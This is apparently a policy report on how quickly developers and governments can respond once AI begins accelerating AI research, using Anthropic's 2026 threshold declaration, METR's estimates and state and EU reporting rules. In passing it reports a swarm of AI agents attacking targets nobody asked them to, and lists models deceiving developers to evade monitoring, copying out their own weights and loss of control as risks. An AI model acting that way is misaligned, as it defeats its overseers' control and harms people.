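# What developers and governments could do within months of an AI research automation trigger

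## The trigger, the candidate responses and how lead time is measured

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes writing training code, running experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. People used to do nearly all of it, but AI companies now give some of it to their own models. If each new model does a larger share of the work on its successor, each generation speeds up the development of the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

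Automating AI research affects safety work largely by reducing the time available for it. Evaluators, company boards and governments need weeks or months to examine a new model and act on what they find, and the more research AI does, the less time separates one generation of models from the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, gives the example of the step between two of its models, o1 and o3, shrinking to four weeks, a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A ten-week safety review would have taken half the interval between two such models at the 2024 pace, but at the faster pace two more generations would arrive before the review was finished.

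Some developers have said in advance how much AI would have to contribute to AI research before they treated the risk differently. That level is an AI research automation trigger. Once a developer reaches its trigger, it and the governments concerned could respond in several ways. The practical question is which responses can work soon enough to matter.

### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has specified its trigger most closely. The current wording is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy; that version took effect on 8 July 2026. Four months later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said that it had met the threshold. There are two ways to meet it:

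1. Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.
2. AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second route requires two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, extra compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models) or a general rise in productivity. The pattern must also be one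 that would probably lead to still greater acceleration if it continued. The words "expect" and "plausible" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met on a forecast, before any measurement shows the doubling, and without proving what caused it.

The policy defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace, the rate at which models would improve without significant AI contributions. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 81, so a doubled pace means something like an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar, since twice the input may not yield twice the progress.

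Anthropic has revised the wording of its trigger several times. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the two thresholds the company had before February 2026. The lower one was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. Version 3.0 merged them into a single test, the compression of two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers could take that to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) settled on faster progress in a note accompanying version 3.1. The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this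 would not count, because the flat trend might continue. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research for some time without meeting the trigger. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement, defined as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels. One is for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. The other is for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

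*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's edition, version 3.1, was still the newest in late September. OpenAI's edition dates from April 2025 and is due for revision.

These triggers differ enough that the same situation could put one company past its trigger and leave another well short. Anthropic's requires the measured pace to rise by a factor of two and OpenAI's by a factor of five, while Google gives no number for "substantially". The triggers also differ on cost. A model four times as expensive as the people it replaced could meet Anthropic's first test but would probably fail Google's.

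The developers' planned responses also differ. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. It also requires an internal review of the safeguards before external release and before high-risk use inside the company, but not for further development to continue. Anthropic plans closer logging of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, security research, and published risk reports with outside review, which periodically assess the catastrophic risks from its models.

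Anthropic's list does not include an automatic pause. Until February 2026, the company had committed to stop training and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. It dropped this commitment, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone falls behind less careful ones and loses the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund think this collective action problem is real, but that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic now says it will delay as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

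### The candidate responses

Since a trigger does not by itself settle what happens next, the options are worth setting out in plain words.

- The developer can notify a government, or the public, that it has met the trigger, and share what it knows about the models concerned.
- It can submit to an external audit, in which people from outside the company examine its models, safeguards and reasoning and report what they find.
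- It can pause or delay the training, internal use or release of a model. A waiting period is one form of this: a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use the new model to improve later ones.
- It can move staff, compute and AI agents from making models more capable to alignment, the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.
- Several laboratories can coordinate, agreeing on safeguards or on limits to compute or pace, so that none loses ground by being careful.
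- A government can act, using powers it already has or passing new ones, to require any of these things or to restrict development directly.

A company can do the first four alone. The last two, which address the whole industry's pace, need other parties to agree or a state to act. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say that some of the protections they recommend achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

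### Lead time

Lead time is the calendar time from the moment a developer meets the trigger to the moment a response has its intended effect. It is the sum of four delays:

lead time = noticing + deciding + carrying out + taking effect

Noticing comes first because a threshold can be met before anyone knows it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its earlier, lower threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public, it allows itself 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. OpenAI's measure of pace adds a delay because the speed-up must last several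 months before it counts. The other half of its test, the superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

The delay also depends on who checks whether the threshold has been crossed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post of May 2026, complains that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators in the published safety documentation for GPT-5.5. A company that certifies its own threshold may have reasons to look slowly. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic used a version of this argument against its own former policy, saying that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so brings very costly measures or a pause. A trigger based on expectation can eliminate this first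 delay, but only if the developer is willing to act on a forecast.

How long a decision takes depends on the people with authority to make it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose.

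Carrying out is the time the work itself takes. In an external review under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive the risk report within a week of its submission to the board, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The review therefore takes about five weeks if everyone keeps to the timetable. The last delay, taking effect, runs from the end of the work until the risk falls, so it never ends for a reviewer's report that nobody acts on.

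A hypothetical case shows how the delays add up. A developer meets its trigger on 1 March. Its staff need until 12 April to be confident of the measurement, and the leadership takes two more weeks to agree on a response. On 26 April the company announces that an outside group will audit its internal models. Arranging contracts, security checks and user accounts takes three weeks, so the auditors start on 17 May. On 12 July they report that the company's monitoring misses AI agents that run long jobs overnight. Engineers rebuild the monitoring, and from 13 September it covers every job.

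| Delay | Dates | Weeks | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 March to 12 April | 6 | None |
| Deciding | 12 to 26 April | 2 | Announced |
| Carrying out | 26 April to 12 July | 11 | Begun 17 May, completed 12 July |
| Taking effect | 12 July to 13 September | 9 | Effective |

The lead time is 28 weeks, and 20 of them come after the announcement.

Whether 28 weeks is too long depends on the response window, which is the time from the trigger until the response can no longer reduce the risk it targets. The window for better protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) closes when somebody steals them. The window for an audit meant to inform a release decision closes at the release.

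### Announced, begun, completed, effective

The four stages in the table need separate dates because companies and governments tend to publicise the earliest stage. A response is announced when someone with authority publicly commits to it, begun when the work starts, completed when the promised action is finished, and effective when it has achieved its purpose. Outsiders often cannot observe this last stage.

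A small real case shows the first gap. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework because progress in its models called for a broader approach. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified a new model by the existing framework's thresholds. The revision had reached only the announced stage, so it would have been wrong to count it as a change in OpenAI's rules from 18 August.

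The stages are not always evenly spaced. A developer can halt a training run within hours of deciding to, so announcement and completion nearly coincide. But if the halt was meant to gain time for safety research, it is effective only once that research has produced something the developer can use.

### Converting months into progress

Once progress has sped up, calendar time understates how much progress happens during a delay. At twice the baseline pace, a response with a lead time of L months arrives after 2L months' worth of baseline progress. At five times the baseline pace, it arrives after 5L months' worth.

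In the invented case, 28 weeks at double pace equal 56 weeks of baseline progress, a little over a year. If effective scale grows ninefold a year at the baseline pace, as in Anthropic's illustration, it would grow by a factor of about 3.3 over 28 weeks, and by nearly 11 at double pace. At OpenAI's Critical pace, those 28 weeks would bring seven advances as large as the one from o1 to o3.

The conversion assumes that the pace holds steady at its new level, which is probably too optimistic. Anthropic intends its threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if it does, the pace will keep rising while the response is under way. If the pace rose steadily from two to four times the baseline over the lead time L, the response would arrive after 3L months' worth of progress at the baseline rate. AI agents may shorten some of the lead time, since they could rebuild a monitoring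 system faster than engineers working alone. They would do less to speed up a board that wants to deliberate or a legislature with a fixed calendar. A pause changes the calculation by slowing the pace itself. While a developer has stopped improving its models, the conversion applies only to competitors that have not.

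## How much time the trigger left: Anthropic, July to November 2026

Anthropic is the only developer so far to declare that it has met its AI research automation trigger. It declared this on 10 November 2026, but it may have met the trigger by mid-July. If so, most of the delay before its response came from Anthropic not knowing, or not being sure, that it had met the trigger.

### The dated record

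Outside evaluators already doubted that Anthropic could reliably detect an acceleration. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its case on automated research inadequately supported. The report drew on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

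Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so the findings were already 30 days old, the maximum the company's policy allows. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had other causes, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blogger at ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noticed less conviction behind that rating than before, because models now scored so near the top of the company's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

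The private version put Anthropic closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR read this version and calculated from one of the leading indicators that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The 1.5 percent gap between that figure and the threshold is much too small to measure reliably. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

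METR made this public on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. A July crossing is therefore possible but not the most likely account. The July date is only the cut-off for the report's data, so any crossing may have happened somewhat earlier.

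Anthropic's chief executive used stronger language a few weeks after the August report. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared the passage about acceleration in this filing and its two amendments. In the October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. By then the prospectus also contained a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),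 Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration came a day after the date on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's document on the model's tests and risks. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the card assesses a single model, while the declaration concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

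| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the August risk report | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, putting acceleration below 2 | 30 |
| September | Amodei writes that AI is advancing "drastically faster" | 48 to 77 |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus | 103 |
| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic admits to having missed an acceleration before | 110 |
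| 5 November | METR publishes its findings | 113 |
| 9 November | Date of the Mythos 5.2 system card | 117 |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic declares the threshold met | 118 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces new measures | 138 |

### Why Anthropic relied on a forecast

Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on the results of its current models. It explained in the same filing that it did so because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

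The lag arises because a benchmark score measures a finished model. Researchers first have to find ideas, test them, train the model and evaluate it, so the score reflects how fast they were working some months earlier. It also takes scores from several models to tell a faster pace from one unusually good result.

Suppose the pace of research doubles on 1 January, and each model takes two months to train and test after the research for it is done. On 1 April the newest tested model reflects the research as it stood on 1 February, so it is only one month ahead of the old trend. If models normally scatter around the trend by up to three months' worth of progress, nobody can distinguish the acceleration from ordinary variation until June. By then the laboratory has made ten months' worth of progress at the old pace in five months. An analyst who wants to see two or three such models before drawing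 a conclusion will have to wait longer.

Better tests would shorten this delay. However, in METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A forecast avoids the wait but is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore knows that Anthropic expects to meet the test, but has little basis for judging whether that expectation is sound. Anthropic has said it is still assessing the data and will publish more.

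### How fast METR thinks progress has become

METR reported its main findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's data and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or near 3 would not have surprised them.

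The evidence that outsiders can see rests on a composite score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

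The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, a result that Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. If the earlier figures were too low, the case that Anthropic had met its trigger would be weaker. The policy compares the present pace with the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI, and a slow stretch before late 2025 would make an ordinary recovery look like a doubling.

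Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is hard to sustain once the internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. A single jump would not meet Anthropic's trigger, which requires a pattern that would probably lead to further acceleration if it continued.

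METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews with staff support both explanations. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

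The finding surprised some people close to the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Four days before Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public version of the report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

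The public evidence alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. The estimate of 1.9 has a plausible range that extends to both sides of 2, and it concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the trigger concerns capabilities as a whole. METR relied more heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. That evidence may well be stronger, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

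### Counting the delay

If the crossing came on 15 July, Anthropic took 118 days to declare it and 138 days to announce its measures. On 30 November, the day of that announcement, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At twice the baseline pace, 138 days would bring 276 days, or about nine months, of baseline progress. Using Anthropic's illustration of ninefold growth per year, models' effective scale would have grown by a factor of about 5.3 in those 138 days, compared with 2.3 at the baseline pace.

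The delay is much shorter if the crossing came in November.

| Assumed crossing | Days to the declaration | Days to the measures | Baseline progress before the measures, at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 118 | 138 | 9.1 months |
| 1 November | 9 | 29 | 1.9 months |
| 10 November | 0 | 20 | 1.3 months |

In the July case, more than four fifths of the delay comes before the declaration. If Anthropic had recognised the crossing on the day it happened and taken the same 20 days to decide on its measures, it would have announced them on 4 August, before it published the risk report.

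The nine-month figure depends on the assumed pace of progress. METR's range runs from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, so 138 days would contain between about six and nearly fourteen months of baseline progress. But at 1.3 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would not have observed a doubling, so there would have been no July crossing to miss.

Other dates are possible because the policy uses the word "expect". If Amodei's September essay shows that Anthropic already expected a doubling, the company took between 41 and 70 days to declare it, depending on which day in September the count starts. But he wrote of drastically faster progress, which may not mean twice as fast. The doubling may also not have happened yet. If it happened on 1 January 2027, the declaration would have come 52 days before it and the measures 32 days before it, as should happen with a trigger based on expectation.

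These counts stop at the announcement of the measures, so the full lead time is longer in every case. But Anthropic had acted before the declaration. METR began work at the company on 12 August, and in September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

### How long the response window might be

How much these delays matter depends on the risk. Amodei gave one estimate in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027, roughly three to ten months after the measures of 30 November. Amodei was already allowing for faster progress,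 so doubling the pace again would count the acceleration twice.

The invented audit in the previous section took effect 22 weeks after the developer noticed that it had met its trigger. The same response would take effect in mid-April 2027 if it started on 10 November, after the earliest date on which Amodei feared such a swarm. If it had started on 15 July, it would have taken effect in mid-December 2026, before the danger period began. The four months that Anthropic may have spent finding out could therefore determine whether a response of ordinary length takes effect in time. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would allow enough alignment work to greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the whole window he describes, so he wants to slow development as well.

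Another way to estimate the window is to ask when AI could do the research without people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) try to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They argue that if such a system were misaligned, using it to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. The window for measures meant to ensure that humans understand and control the process probably closes around the time such a system arrives.

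They start from METR's figures and put the acceleration due to AI alone at 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.) They then use several methods, all of which assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Method | Forecast date | Months after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 | 3 |
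| Extrapolating the quality of models' research judgement | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Extrapolating how much each gain in benchmark scores speeds up research | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Extrapolating staff's own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

The earliest date deserves the least confidence. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4 percent. Restricting the model to the few runs that matched the acceleration does not fix the underlying error, and the group says it has not worked out the cause. When the group also required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Even so, all the forecasters now expect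 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the simple extrapolations do not depend on the full model.

Competition could leave less time for a developer acting alone. Anthropic has said that it will delay as needed if it has a clear lead, but a lead lasts half as long when the pursuer's pace doubles. If Chinese developers were behind by six to twelve months of baseline progress, they would need that long to reach the point where an American laboratory stopped, or three to six months if AI had also doubled their pace. Gaps among the leading American laboratories are hard to observe because the companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. A three-month gap would last about six weeks against a rival moving at double pace. Theft could remove the lead altogether. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal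 the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights.

### Whether compute limits the speed-up

The shortest of these windows depend on faster research leading to still faster research. The main reason to doubt this is that ideas need testing, and tests use compute. AI may let a researcher set up an experiment in an afternoon, but the researcher still has to wait for a training run. Opinion was already divided before METR's findings. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown research centre, describes some observers who expected AI research to become fully automated and others who saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

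Cotra's calculation shows how much compute matters. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, the algorithms must improve by a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

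Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. The requirement then grows because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra's estimate for the present, which is very uncertain, is about 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but the calculation explains how staff could work twelve times faster while overall progress only doubles.

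The square root in this formula slows progress but does not stop it. On a stricter view, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra labour achieves nothing once the compute is fully in use. The same reasoning applies to how a researcher divides the day. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered people who spend half their time on work other than coding. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can only double their output.

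Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that METR's finding rules out the strictest version of this view for AI research as a whole, because progress had roughly doubled even though only the growth of labour had accelerated, not the growth of compute. He thinks compute could quite possibly become the constraint later, and says this was always the more plausible form of the objection. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers would need larger training runs to discover them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

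In practice, compute is growing too. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in compute commitments (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Spending on that scale may only keep compute growing at its earlier rate, but the additional AI labour will still have compute for more experiments each year.

It remains uncertain whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first of ten equal improvements takes four months. If each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before, all ten take about 18 months. If each takes four months, they take 40 months, and if each takes 20% longer than the one before, they take nearly nine years. Davidson has published a simple model in which each improvement takes less time than the last. According to Lifland and colleagues, it predicts superintelligence in about a year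 if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Davidson regards METR's findings as moderate evidence that they can, but says it "still could go either way".

A limit on compute would lengthen the window, though perhaps not by much. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend with no further acceleration and still expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Davidson cites estimates, including one from the research organisation Forethought, that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the gains did not compound. He does not think society could handle even that pace.

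## Notifying and briefing governments

Notification is the quickest response, because a developer that has met its trigger can tell a government within hours of deciding to. The law may not require it, though. California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but none has a rule that plainly covers a company whose research has sped up without anything going wrong.

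### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
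- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last type of incident can happen before anyone is harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident types to those that result in harm. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

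New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote it to follow California's definitions closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A federal challenge could still block it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both states' laws as possible prime targets of an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

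In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The deadlines are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

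Even without an incident, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model in the EU. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, and signatories must update it if something later materially undermines that explanation.

| Rules | What the developer sends | Recipient | Deadline | Needs an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident report | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
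| SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
| RAISE Act | Incident report | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Summary of risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | No |
| EU Code | Incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Yes |
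| EU Code | Updated Model Report | AI Office | Five business days after the developer approves the update | No |

Both states also give developers only 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Meeting a trigger without an incident

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, reporting a faster pace of research and an expectation about future models. Neither is an incident under any of the three sets of rules, so the short deadlines did not apply.

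The periodic summaries come closer, but California defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster research is none of these, although it could make all of them happen sooner. If a developer's risk assessment connected the speed-up to a possible loss of control, the summary would presumably have to cover it. If the developer treated the speed-up only as a matter of pace, it could argue that it had nothing to send. Anthropic says in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, not as any statute defines it, and that it deals with SB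 53 in separate documents.

Even a summary that covers the speed-up may arrive late. If a developer on a three-month schedule sent a summary on 9 November and met its trigger the next day, its next summary would not be due until 9 February. At double the baseline pace, six months' worth of progress would happen in that time. The summary might also contain little, because SB 53 requires only "a summary" and does not specify that the state must receive estimates as precise as those in the private version of Anthropic's August report.

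The EU's code is the only one of the three to mention AI research automation. It lists the capability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other models. In the Model Report, the developer must describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office receives this without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it is entitled to see more than readers of a public risk report.

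Even so, a developer could meet a trigger and still report nothing new under the code. The duty to update a Model Report depends on whether the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and the developer is the first to judge that. Anthropic, which signed the code in 2025, had rated the risk from its July models as low and did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. It could argue that its declaration concerned later models and changed nothing about those already on sale. A full Model Report on a new model is due only at release, so the AI Office might not receive one for a model that had been speeding up research inside the company for months.

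EU law already requires developers to report when a model crosses a threshold, even if no incident has occurred. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this condition. The rule works because developers can plan and count training operations. A rule about the pace of research would be much harder to apply, since METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely with its assumptions.

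Anthropic's own policy also did not require it to tell a government. Its promise to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days does not clearly cover a forecast about future models. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to write recommendations on early detection and share them with policymakers, but it has no equivalent plan for automated research.

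If a large developer promised in its published safety framework to notify the state within 72 hours of meeting its trigger, California and New York could enforce that promise without passing a new law. Both states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York's legislature also allowed the new office to consider additional reporting requirements, and the office could use that power to require these notices from every large developer.

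In November, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the declaration to a government as a safety matter. The declaration reached the Securities and Exchange Commission through Anthropic's prospectus, but the SEC reviews filings to protect investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic may still have briefed a government privately, which outsiders would have little way of knowing. Even the summaries that SB 53 requires are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see incident reports, but that these may be redacted if companies claim trade secrecy.

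Officials could also hear from the company's employees. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Rival companies may also find out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern". The institute found the details of the arrangement unclear.

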